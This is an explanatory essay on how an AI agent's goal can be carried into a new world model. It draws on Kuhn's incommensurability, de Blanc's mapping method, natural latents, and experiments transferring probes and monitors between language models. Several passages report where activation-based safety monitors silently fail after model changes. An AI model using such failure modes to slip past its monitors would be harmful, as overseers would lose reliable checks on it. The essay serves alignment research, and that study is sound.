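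For this reason, Kuhn says that learning an old theory produces "bilinguals, not translators". A bilingual must always remember which vocabulary is in use. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend thought that a person could use concepts from two incommensurable theories on different occasions, but not in the same argument.

The two-model agent already keeps its vocabularies mostly separate, because it uses the old kinds only to score outcomes. Suppose its goal, written in Ptolemy's terms, is to photograph every planet. If it kept the word "planet" but updated the meaning, it would drop the Sun and the Moon from its list and add the Earth. If it evaluates outcomes with the old classification, it still wants photographs of the original seven, and it uses Copernican astronomy to work out where to point the camera. But Feyerabend's limit shows where the design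 is vulnerable. The expected-utility calculation combines probabilities from the new model with values from the old one, and any confusion between the two senses of "planet" would enter through the interpreter that joins the two models.

Kuhn's example of the cat on the mat suggests that incommensurability doesn't make such an interpreter impossible. No French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true, because French divides floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and others. But for each particular cat on a particular mat there is a French sentence that describes the situation, and a bilingual can look at any floor covering and say whether it is a mat. An interpreter that classifies one state at a time needs only the bilingual's ability to judge each case.

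The same example weakens the case against rewriting the goal. An agent that stores the value its interpreter assigns to each state of the new model has rewritten the goal without finding an equivalent for the old term. If Kuhn's argument is sound, it rules out only a compact definition in new terms that matches the old goal everywhere. That is still a serious limitation, since no agent could list every state of a realistic model.

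### Can anyone understand an untranslatable theory?

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam thought that Kuhn had refuted himself. Davidson remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing how things were before a revolution using post-revolutionary language. Putnam called it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length.

Davidson also argued more generally, as Melogno explains, that if nothing a stranger utters can be translated into our language, we have no good reason to think the stranger is speaking at all. If we recognise the sounds as speech, we have already begun to translate them. One could similarly argue that if the agent's interpreter can't connect any new-model state with the old goal, it is hard to say in what sense the agent still has that goal.

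Kuhn and Feyerabend both replied that a person can learn a language without translating it, as children do. On this view the historian learns the old vocabulary and then teaches it to the reader. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, makes the reply more precise by distinguishing translation, a relation between two languages that depends on what each can express, from understanding, a relation between a speaker and one language. A speaker can therefore understand two languages even if one cannot express what the other can.

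Sankey also explains that the historian uses a natural language such as English, which contains the vocabularies of phlogiston and oxygen chemistry as small sublanguages. Neither sublanguage can express everything in the other, but English also has words for flames, metals and glass vessels, which the historian can use to discuss both theories and compare what their terms apply to.

One objection to this reply is that anything a historian can explain in English must be translatable into English. Sankey agrees that this is sometimes true but says some terms make sense only within their theory, so a reader has to learn them there. English can take in such terms because it has no fixed boundaries, but oxygen chemistry can't take in "phlogiston" as the name of a real substance because its laws don't allow for such a substance.

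An agent may have much less shared background than a historian does. In de Blanc's version of the problem, the old and new models share only actions and sensor signals. If the new model changes the physics but keeps the old representations of rooms, people and thermometers, the agent can use these to identify what its old terms applied to. Sankey's reply therefore gives designers a reason to preserve such everyday representations when the agent learns a new theory.

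Some philosophers think Kuhn drew the distinction too sharply. Mary Hesse objected that any real translation requires some interpretation. Melogno answers that a translator's skill can't create an equivalent that the language lacks. Kindi argues instead that concepts are open-ended patterns of use with no fixed core. On this view, translation is a practical problem that a fluent bilingual can solve case by case, sometimes in more than one acceptable way. This is fairly close to what an interpreter does, but it is a difficulty for a designer who wants a single correct value for each outcome.

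### Keeping the reference and losing the meaning

Even if translation fails, two theories can still be about the same things. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that terms with different meanings can refer to the same thing, so statements using them can agree or conflict. Priestley and Lavoisier could disagree about a gas in a jar without sharing a word for it. Sankey accepts this and concludes that untranslatable theories may still be comparable.

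Scheffler's point is encouraging for anyone who wants to rewrite an agent's goal. A utility function only has to assign the right numbers to outcomes, so the new wording doesn't have to mean the same as the old. If a procedure could preserve what "diamond" refers to, the agent would still make diamonds even if the procedure lost everything else that Kuhn cared about.

Putnam proposed how reference might survive a change of theory. People attach a term to some samples, and from then on it refers to everything of the same kind, whatever they believe about that kind. According to McDowell (2025), this is supposed to rule out incommensurability because, if the things a term applies to are part of its meaning, that part stays constant when the theory changes.

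Kuhn thinks this works very well for gold, which has almost always been the substance with atomic number 79. It works less well for water. In 1750 chemists regarded liquidity as an essential property of water, so the word did not cover ice or steam, whereas the formula H₂O covers all three. To recover the old reference, one has to specify both H₂O and liquidity, and once a kind needs two essential properties, it is unclear why it shouldn't need three or four. If an agent whose goal is to keep 100 kilograms of water in a tank rewrites "water" as "H₂O", a 100-kilogram block of ice will satisfy the goal.

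Sankey identifies a related problem. Any sample a person points to belongs to many kinds at once, so the person also has to indicate which kind is meant. Priestley took his sample to be a variety of air, which he considered an element, while Lavoisier took the same sample to be a distinct element in gaseous form. The labelled records an agent might use to build its interpreter have the same problem. A hundred records of liquid water labelled "water" don't determine whether ice counts as water, but a few records of ice labelled "not water" would.

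### From the historian to the agent

The historian's situation only partly matches the agent's. Kuhn's first premise, that the two vocabularies classify some things so differently that exact equivalents don't exist, is true of some changes of model but not all. When the diamond maker merely finds a more efficient way to store molecules in its model, an exact equivalent exists and the agent can rewrite its goal without loss.

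The second premise is that replacing an old text's terms with modern ones changes its content. A procedure that rewrites a goal could change the goal's content in the same way, because it also replaces the old terms and discards the connections between them.

Kuhn's third premise is that a person can nevertheless learn to use the old terms. The agent has an advantage because it started with the old model and has to learn only the new one. It is more like a scientist who lives through a revolution than a historian. A bilingual person also has to keep the two vocabularies separate, and the agent does so by using them for different purposes.

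Kuhn concludes from these premises that people can understand a theory they can't translate. But an agent has to act on its old model as well as understand it. A historian can master Ptolemy's astronomy without having to steer a ship by it. Kuhn reserves the old vocabulary for special purposes such as history, philosophy and certain kinds of fiction, whereas the agent uses its old vocabulary for every decision.

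Pärnpuu gives an example that shows why this matters, although not in connection with Kuhn. Suppose someone in the Middle Ages had built a machine to eradicate disease, with a model in which witches cause disease. A historian can learn exactly whom people considered a witch without wishing them harm. But if the machine's utility function counts witches and the machine keeps its old model, it will go on killing them after it has learned about bacteria. If the function counts sick people, the machine will use its new model to target bacteria instead. Keeping the old model preserves whatever goal the programmer wrote down, including any mistaken theory it contains.

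Understanding an old vocabulary also doesn't extend it to new cases. Kuhn asks whether people who first met an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young should have called it a mammal. The old vocabulary didn't settle the question, even for its most fluent speakers. People eventually revised the vocabulary so that the animal counted as a mammal, but "mammal" no longer meant quite what it had before. An agent with perfect command of its old model would face the same problem when it reached a situation the model didn't describe.

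Speakers who agree about every familiar case can also disagree about an unfamiliar one. Kuhn imagines two physics students who learn the word "mass" differently. One learns it through Newton's second law, by which an object that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared under a force of 10 newtons has a mass of 5 kilograms. The other learns it through the law of gravity, from the pull between bodies, and also arrives at 5 kilograms. Nobody would notice a difference in ordinary work. But if observations of the Moon conflicted with Newton's theory, the first student could consider changing the law of gravity but would feel bound to keep the second law, while the other student would do the opposite.

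Two agents could differ in the same way. If both aimed to deliver a 5-kilogram load, and a future theory put the two measures at 5.0 and 5.1 kilograms, they would disagree about whether the load was right. Their earlier behaviour would not have revealed the difference. A designer who wants to keep an old model therefore has to consider how the agent learned its terms as well as how it applies them.

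### Pärnpuu's ranking of cases

Pärnpuu's thesis applies incommensurability directly to AI goals, though it draws on Feyerabend's 1962 paper rather than Kuhn's distinction. Pärnpuu argues that ontological crises are not a single problem and ranks three kinds that involve a change in a model's level of detail.

| Case | Example | What the agent needs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge laws | Heat and the motion of molecules | A law that links a term in one model to a term in the other | Easiest |
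| Multiple realisability | Pain in humans and in chimpanzees | More observations, or some grasp of the theory | Intermediate |
| Incommensurability | Newtonian and relativistic mass | An understanding of both theories | Hardest |

Multiple realisability means that one higher-level kind corresponds to many lower-level ones. For example, several combinations of genes can produce blue eyes, and an agent that knows of only one combination won't notice the problem. More observations can correct this. According to Pärnpuu, they don't help with incommensurable theories, because both theories can account for the same observations and no logical link connects their concepts. The agent would need to understand the theories, and Pärnpuu leaves open what understanding would be in a machine. Kuhn's account of language learning suggests a partial answer, the ability to apply each theory's terms correctly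 to particular cases.

The ranking is a reasonable guide to how hard it is to find an exact translation, but its boundaries are open to dispute. Pärnpuu places the molecular theory of heat among the easiest cases. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend, whose work supplies the hardest category, held that this theory's concept of temperature is incommensurable with the one in the older theory of heat.

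Difficulty of translation is also a poor guide to how badly a goal will go wrong. In relativity, the mass of a moving object in the sense closest to Newton's exceeds its mass at rest by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light the factor is about 2.3, but at 1% it is only 1.00005. An agent that manages the stock of a warehouse by Newtonian mass could adopt relativity, fail to find any exact translation of its goal, and still never misjudge a crate by a noticeable amount. An agent that replaced "water" with "H₂O" could fill the tank with ice on its first day.

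## How do isomorphism-based methods carry a goal into a new model?

An agent that rewrites its goal for a new model needs a way to judge the translation. In de Blanc's method, the ideal is an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the states of the two models that preserves all transitions and observations. If the new model only renames the old states, an isomorphism exists and the agent can translate its goal without loss. Otherwise, the agent searches for the mapping that comes closest to an isomorphism.

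### De Blanc's mapping

De Blanc writes a model's tables as matrices with one column per state. The transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x, and the output matrix A gives the probability of each signal the agent may sense. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

The mapping φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. With n₀ old states and n₁ new ones, φ is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns, and each column sums to 1. It acts as an interpreter, since its entry for old state s₀ and new state s₁ is the probability q(s₀ | s₁) in the expected-utility formula. The new utility function is U∘φ, which applies φ first and then U, and it equals the inner sum of that formula.

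De Blanc requires three things of φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. The third requirement matters most in practice, because an agent has little reason to replace a model with an exact copy. De Blanc expects it to apply often because both models describe the same reality and should therefore resemble it and each other. This is plausible when a building turns out to have one more room than the agent thought, but less so when the agent moves from classical to quantum physics, as in the temperature example.

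The models' structure also doesn't always determine a single mapping. Suppose both models contain two rooms that look the same, and the agent's only action takes it from either room to the other. Swapping the rooms preserves every transition and observation, so the swap is an isomorphism, just as mapping each room to itself is. If the goal is to be in one particular room, the search could return either mapping, and the swap would move the goal to the other room.

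### How the search scores a mapping

De Blanc scores a mapping partly by bisimulation, a notion from computer science that means each of two systems can simulate the other. This requires a second mapping, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. To simulate the new model with the old one, the agent translates a new state into old terms with φ, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The matrix for these three steps, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. For the new model to simulate the old one, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.

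Kullback-Leibler divergence makes "close" precise. It measures how far an approximate distribution Q is from a true distribution P:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives it a probability of 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If Q rules out something that P allows, it is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, taking each model's own matrix as the truth and the simulated one as the approximation. The agent then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

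$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D_{KL}(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D_{KL}(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The two sensor terms here correct the published formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in place of A₁φ⁻¹. Those products are undefined in de Blanc's own example, where φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows. He writes that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀, which makes sense because both models use the same signals, so a prediction about a signal doesn't need to be translated back.

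### The corridor example

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It senses whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others.

The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the most natural answer is that it should still go to the right end. One could argue, less plausibly, that it should stop one cell short, because the corridor is longer than it expected.

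The search used simple hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the total. It found several local optima, which are mappings that no small change improves. De Blanc reports the best result from ten runs.

| New cell | Old cell, according to φ | New utility | Probability of returning to the same new cell after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
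| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The utility is 1 only at the right end, as one would expect. The middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, and φ splits it almost evenly between the two nearest old cells.

The simulation is less accurate than the utilities. Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right, which takes it to new cell 3. In the simulation, new cell 2 maps to old cell 2, and the move leads to old cell 3. φ⁻¹ then translates old cell 3 as new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and as the correct cell, new cell 3, with probability only 0.283, which adds about 1.26 to the total. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because crossing the new corridor takes four moves and crossing the old one takes only three.

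The last column of the table comes from the matrix φ⁻¹φ, which translates a new state into old terms and back. De Blanc describes this matrix as close to an identity matrix, in which every state would return to itself. That is generous for the middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. Four cells can't keep five apart, so the return probabilities could never have added up to more than 4, and here they add up to 3.71. In the other direction, from old to new and back, the two inner cells return with probabilities of about 0.85. (One printed entry in that matrix, 0.137, should be 0.001, since its column otherwise adds up to more than 1.)

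The poor round trip does no harm here because the middle cell and its neighbours are all worth 0. The corridor is also an easy test because each end has its own signal. The term that compares A₁ with A₀φ is zero only if φ sends the new right end, and no other cell, to the old right end, so the sensors alone determine the utilities. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the new utilities would have been 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would still go to cell 2, but it would value the middle cell about half as much as the goal only because the corridor had grown.

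De Blanc presents the method as a starting point and lists several things it can't yet handle. Its models have finitely many states, whereas physical theories usually describe continuous quantities. It assumes that one step of the old model lasts as long as one step of the new one, although a more detailed theory often uses shorter steps. The search is also intractable for large models. A model that tracks only 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and each needs its own column in φ.

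### When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

De Blanc's search looks for the closest mapping even when no mapping is good. *Natural Latents* instead examines what conditions a concept must meet for a translation to be certain. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature behind a set of thermometer readings.

Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and let Λ₀ be a latent in the old model and Λ₁ one in the new model. The theorem requires the following:

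- Both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ (agreement on observables).
- In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent is known (mediation).
- X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ₀, and so is X₂ alone (redundancy).

A latent that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions is a *natural latent*. If Λ₀ is natural, then by the theorem it is a function of Λ₁, so the value of the old latent can be worked out from the value of the new one. This is because Λ₁ must capture anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, or they would still be related after Λ₁ was known. Redundancy makes Λ₀ something they have in common, so Λ₁ must determine it.

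The redundancy condition is also necessary for the guarantee. X₁ itself counts as a mediator, because once X₁ is known, it has no variation left to correlate with X₂. A new model could therefore use X₁ as its latent, so the guarantee can cover every possible new model only if X₁ determines Λ₀. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine Λ₀, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

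Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the details of two distant portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. So if the quantum model of de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent agrees with its classical model about instrument readings in two parts of the region, and explains how those readings are related, the quantum model must contain the information that "temperature" carried in the classical one.

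Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. *Natural Latents* gives an example in which someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, except when the coin is almost fair, and the average uncertainty about one majority given the other batch is 0.058 bits. (A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit.) By the theorem, a model that tracks the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

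An agent can switch to a model that predicts better and still meet the agreement condition, because the old and new models have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. A designer could check whether the quantities in a goal are natural latents of the old model before anyone knows what the new model will be.

However, some goals will fail that check. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of observations have no such quantity. Suppose the goal concerns the average temperature of two rooms with separate heaters. The average can't be determined from either room alone, so it is not a natural latent over the two rooms. The designer could instead use the temperature of each room, which can be determined separately from different parts of that room, and have the agent calculate the average. It is much less clear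 how to do this for a goal about people's welfare. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a function from the new latent to the old one exists, so the agent still has to find that function.

### Carrying concepts between neural networks

Researchers can test such mappings on neural networks, using one network to stand in for the old model and another for the new one. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and two networks trained separately produce different activations for the same text. A *probe*, a simple formula that scores activations for a property such as truthfulness, stands in for the utility function.

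Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) describe the closest counterpart to φ and φ⁻¹ in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained two linear maps together, one from a smaller language model to a larger one and one back, with a penalty when a round trip failed to return the original activations. Round trips from the small model raised its error in predicting the next word by less than 1%, while round trips from the large model raised its error by between 1.4% and 13%. In the corridor, too, a round trip through the model with fewer states loses more.

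Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller of two Pythia models worked about as well on the larger model as a probe trained there. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering directions, which are vectors added to a network's activations to change its behavior. Directions meant to make a model answer in another language worked well for some languages and badly for others. In the GPT-2 models, features that track sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, but features that track meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. This is a concern because goals are nearly always about meaning. The test was also easy, because the models in each pair came from the same family and had learned from the same kind of data.

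Scoring tends to carry over to a new model better than steering. To use an old probe on a new network, one maps the new activations back to the old network's terms and scores them there, as U∘φ does. A steering direction is mapped from the old network to the new one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two among three language models from different families, using maps fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probe. The carried steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases.

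Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set beforehand, so this is only a tendency. Their measure also makes the probes look better than they are, because nearly perfect probes score so close to the maximum that their scores can differ only slightly. On a scale without that ceiling, the carried probes kept 65–79%. The tendency is still mildly encouraging for carrying over a goal, since a utility function only has to score states.

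#### What the map has to cover

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* for why earlier attempts to map between networks had mixed results. They tested 110 ordered pairs drawn from 11 language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each source model, they found a "correctness direction" by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions with known answers. They then used a linear map to transfer this direction to the target model, where they used it to pick answers. They counted a transfer as successful if it matched the improvement from the target's own correctness direction.

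A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 77% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it recovered only 16%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding unlabelled candidate answers from 200 questions per set to the map's data raised these figures to 98% and 88%. A sentiment probe that had been about 8 percentage points less accurate than the target model's own probe became just as accurate. A map fitted only on arithmetic word problems was nearly useless for sentiment and made the ARC answers worse than using no direction.

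The ARC result is instructive because the ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC. They contained no candidate answers, though, and the correctness direction reads a question followed by an answer. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score c between 0 and 1 for how much of a direction lies where the map has data. If the two networks correspond linearly in that region, the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

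$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where κ depends on the pair of networks and is at least 1. For ARC, the extra data raised c from 0.58 to 0.83. With κ at its minimum, that lowers the largest possible angle from about 55 degrees to 34. The score needs no labels from the target, and it tracked success reasonably well, with rank correlations of about 0.7 for the two question sets and 0.45 for sentiment.

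In a related test, maps fitted on one subject area worked moderately well on new prompts from the same area, but in 90% of the combinations with other areas they predicted the target's activations worse than guessing the average. An agent in a new environment has the same difficulty, because it can fit φ only to situations it has data on. The coverage score would at least show when a plan led outside those situations.

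#### How much structure do networks share?

De Blanc wanted φ to depend on structure alone, and two recent experiments bear on whether separately trained networks share enough structure for that. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) represented each word by the direction in a network that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They restricted the map between networks to a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles among the matched directions and is therefore close to an isomorphism. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, in 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families.

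The test was whether a carried direction caused the same pattern of side effects as the receiving network's own direction. For example, pushing a network towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely. In late layers, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best unrestricted linear map. Directions from models trained only on text also worked on images. When the researchers gave a vision-language model a picture of two dogs and added a carried "elephant minus dog" direction to one half, the model reported an elephant in that half. This worked 92% of the time across 24 such pairs of objects.

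But that vision-language model had learned from paired text and images, and less of a concept carried over when the two networks' training had less in common. In image classifiers that had never seen text, carried-over directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions. Two-thirds of the increase they produced was also shared with closely related classes, so much of what carried over was the general category rather than the particular object.

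Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose several hundred example texts as anchors and described every other text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. These lists of angles mean the same thing in any network, so a probe trained on lists from one network can work on lists from another without a fitted map between the two. On average, across trivia, safety monitoring and mathematics, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the receiving network.

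In one check that comes close to de Blanc's first requirement, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors of two networks using only the distances between them. They recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. Probes that used this mostly wrong matching still kept more than 90% of their original score, presumably because a wrongly matched anchor was often similar to the right one. So the networks do share structure that a search can find, although the researchers had already given both networks the same set of anchors.

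The most worrying failure also comes from this experiment. A probe carried over to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct scored 52.4, on a scale where 50 is chance. A probe trained directly on that model scored about 78.5, so the model contained information that the carried probe failed to detect. The same method had worked well on GPT-OSS for trivia. Without labelled examples from the new model, nobody would have noticed the failure, because a failed probe still returns a score for every input.

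#### Updating a single network

An agent that keeps learning is perhaps more like one network before and after an update than like two unrelated networks. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, then changed the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Duan called a drop in a probe's score large if it was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Compressing the models' numbers to save memory caused a large drop in only 1–3% of cases, but further training caused one in 43–54%. Scores declined most for probes that detect private information.

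These failures were much easier to fix than the one on GPT-OSS. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the updates had moved the information without destroying it. Realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 damaged cases on which Duan tried it. An agent could therefore reasonably change its model in small steps and realign its goal after each one, but Duan tested repairs only after single updates, and small errors might add up over many steps.

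All of these networks learned from human text or images, and the researchers tested everyday properties such as truth and sentiment. No experiment involved a change as deep as the one from classical to quantum physics, so success rates would probably be lower for an agent in a severe ontological crisis.

### Rerunning a program that recognises the valued object

A designer could also write a program that takes any world model as input and picks out the thing the agent values. The agent would rerun the program whenever it adopted a new model. This avoids matching two whole models, because the goal requires only that the agent find the thing it values.

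In the corridor, the program might look for the state in which moving right changes nothing. It returns cell 4 in the old model and cell 5 in the new one, without having to determine what the middle cell corresponds to. Another program might look for the state three moves to the right of the left end. It returns cell 4 in both models, which in the new one is one short of the end, the answer de Blanc was only barely willing to consider. Both programs return the same cell in the old model, so the designer has to decide which of them expresses the goal. In de Blanc's method, that choice follows from the scoring formula.

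Such a program has to use things that every model will have, such as actions, sensor signals and the relations between them. If it relies on the internal vocabulary of one model, it will fail like the diamond counter that looks for type-6 objects. Hibbard's specifications, which an agent matches against whatever structure its model has learned, are an early version of the idea. The conditions for natural latents could also serve as a specification. For example, a program could search each new model for a quantity that can be determined from either of two parts of a gas and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Any two quantities that meet these conditions exactly are functions of each other, so the search can't return two answers that carry different information.

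For most concepts nobody can write down such conditions, so the practical substitute is to rerun a training procedure on labelled examples. Armstrong and colleagues compared this with transferring a correctness direction from another network. They also tried finding the direction in the new network without labels, by taking the direction along which its activations varied most. Each figure is the share of the usual improvement that a method achieved, and a negative figure means the method did worse than using no direction.

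| Examples from the new network | Carried over | Retrained with labels | Found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | 70% | −76% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | 109% | −14% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 96% | 81% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 101% | 86% |

Retraining did best in every row. Its score could exceed 100% because the reference direction used only 50 labelled questions. In one other comparison, a sentiment probe carried over with the help of 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one trained on 10 labelled reviews. Without labels, the new network's main direction of variation was often something other than correctness.

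Carrying a probe over appeals to researchers because it saves labelling. An agent with labelled records of its past observations already has the labels it needs for situations like those in its records. For these situations, rerunning the training procedure is probably better, and a carried-over probe would be most useful as a check on the result.

Suppose, finally, that the corridor is a ring with no ends. A program that looks for the state in which moving right changes nothing will return nothing, so the agent can detect that no state matches its goal. De Blanc's search also fails, because no cell in the ring can produce the right-end signal that the old model predicts, so the last term of the total is infinite for every mapping. A retrained probe would give no such warning, because it would still score each cell for its resemblance to a right end, and the agent would go to the highest-scoring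 cell.

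## When do keeping the old model and mapping between models give different results?

An agent that translates its goal into a new model often behaves exactly like one that keeps its old model for evaluation. Their behaviour differs only when the interpreter, or the rule for scoring plans, does something that a fixed table of values can't do.

### When the designs coincide

In the temperature example, the agent could work out the value of each new-model state once and use the results as its new utility function. This is possible whenever the interpreter never changes, looks only at the new-model state, and gives every new-model state a full probability distribution over old ones. The stored values

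$$V(s_1)=\sum_{s_0}q(s_0\mid s_1)\,U(s_0)$$

are then all the agent needs, and it could delete its old model without changing any of its choices.

Suppose we write U as a row of numbers, φ as the interpreter's table and p as a column with the probability of each new-model state after some action. An agent that rewrites its goal computes (Uφ)p, which translates the values and then applies them to its prediction. An agent that keeps its old model computes U(φp), which translates the prediction and then applies the old values. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the two agents give every action the same score.

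De Blanc's φ meets all the conditions, so any complaint about the values it produces also applies to an agent that keeps its old model and uses φ as the interpreter. This is true however the agent got φ. In a 2013 response to de Blanc's paper, Thomas Colthurst doubted that an agent would normally have to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how the new terms relate to the old ones. For example, special relativity capped speeds at the speed of light but also supplied a rule for combining them. If a discovery comes with a mapping, both designs can use it.

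### Two rooms that look the same

Structure alone can permit opposite mappings, as in the earlier example of two identical rooms. To see what would determine which mapping is right, suppose the old model has a left room worth 1 and a right room worth 0, while the new model has rooms labeled 1 and 2. In either room, the agent can switch rooms or stay where it is.

Two mappings have a total divergence of zero. One gives rooms 1 and 2 the values 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. A mapping that split each room evenly would have a divergence of about 5.5, so de Blanc's search won't return a mix of the two. The search's random starting point determines which of the two it returns, and half the time the agent will go to the wrong room and stay there.

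The agent can tell the rooms apart using a record of where it was, but not by observing them further, because they behave identically. If the agent noted that it was in the left room when it changed models, and that room is room 1 in the new model, then room 1 is the left room. De Blanc's models have no starting state, so they can't represent this fact. Even if the record had a 10% chance of being wrong, the rooms would get values of 0.9 and 0.1, which ranks them correctly.

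But once the agent has consulted the record, its interpreter is a fixed table again, and the agent could delete the old model. So the example is a reason to build the interpreter from records as well as structure, but not yet a reason to keep the old model permanently.

### Interpreters that depend on the past

Some interpreters need the agent's history every time. Suppose the goal is to keep an heirloom vase on a shelf, and a perfect copy sits in a cupboard. The old model tracks which vase is which. The new model describes only arrangements of particles, so swapping the vases produces the same state. No function of that state can give different values before and after the swap, but an interpreter with a record of who moved what can.

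The two methods can be made equivalent again by assigning values to whole histories instead of states. Lang and Forré (2025) do this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A map they call the person's ontology describes each history by how strongly it shows each of several features, and the history's value is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the person likes that feature. So in principle, the agent with the vases could still rewrite its goal.

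A plain table with a value for each history may be too large to be practical. With two actions and three possible signals, there are about 60 million histories of ten steps. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, which discusses de Blanc's problem as related work, raises a similar concern about replacing a reward that the agent can't perceive with an equivalent one. The equivalent reward is more complex, and a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to use it. Keeping the old model and the interpreter separate often stores the same preferences more compactly.

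### Interpreters that change

In the earlier temperature example, state B was worth 0.6 because six of its ten records were labelled "warm". Suppose an even newer model splits B into B₁ and B₂. An agent that rewrote its goal and deleted everything else knows only that B was worth 0.6, so it has to give both new states that value. An agent that kept its labelled records can sort them into the new states. If all six warm records fall in B₁ and all four cold ones in B₂, it will value B₁ at 1 and B₂ at 0 and choose B₁, while the other agent is indifferent.

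A reader in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked whether an agent that used Kullback-Leibler divergence might behave erratically as it moved from model to model, because the divergence is not symmetrical. But de Blanc's total includes a term for each direction, so swapping the models leaves it unchanged. The agent in the example lost the distinction because it translated through an intermediate model that was too coarse, and nothing in that model could restore the distinction.

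The possibility of revision also affects what the agent does beforehand. Action X led to A or B with equal probability and was worth 0.8, while action Y was worth 0.7. Suppose B's value of 0.6 expresses uncertainty about whether B is warm, and the agent can ask a programmer before it acts. If the programmer says yes, X is worth 1. If the programmer says no, X is worth only 0.5 and the agent switches to Y. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, compared with 0.8 for taking X without asking. An agent that had stored 0.6 as the final value of B would have no reason to ask.

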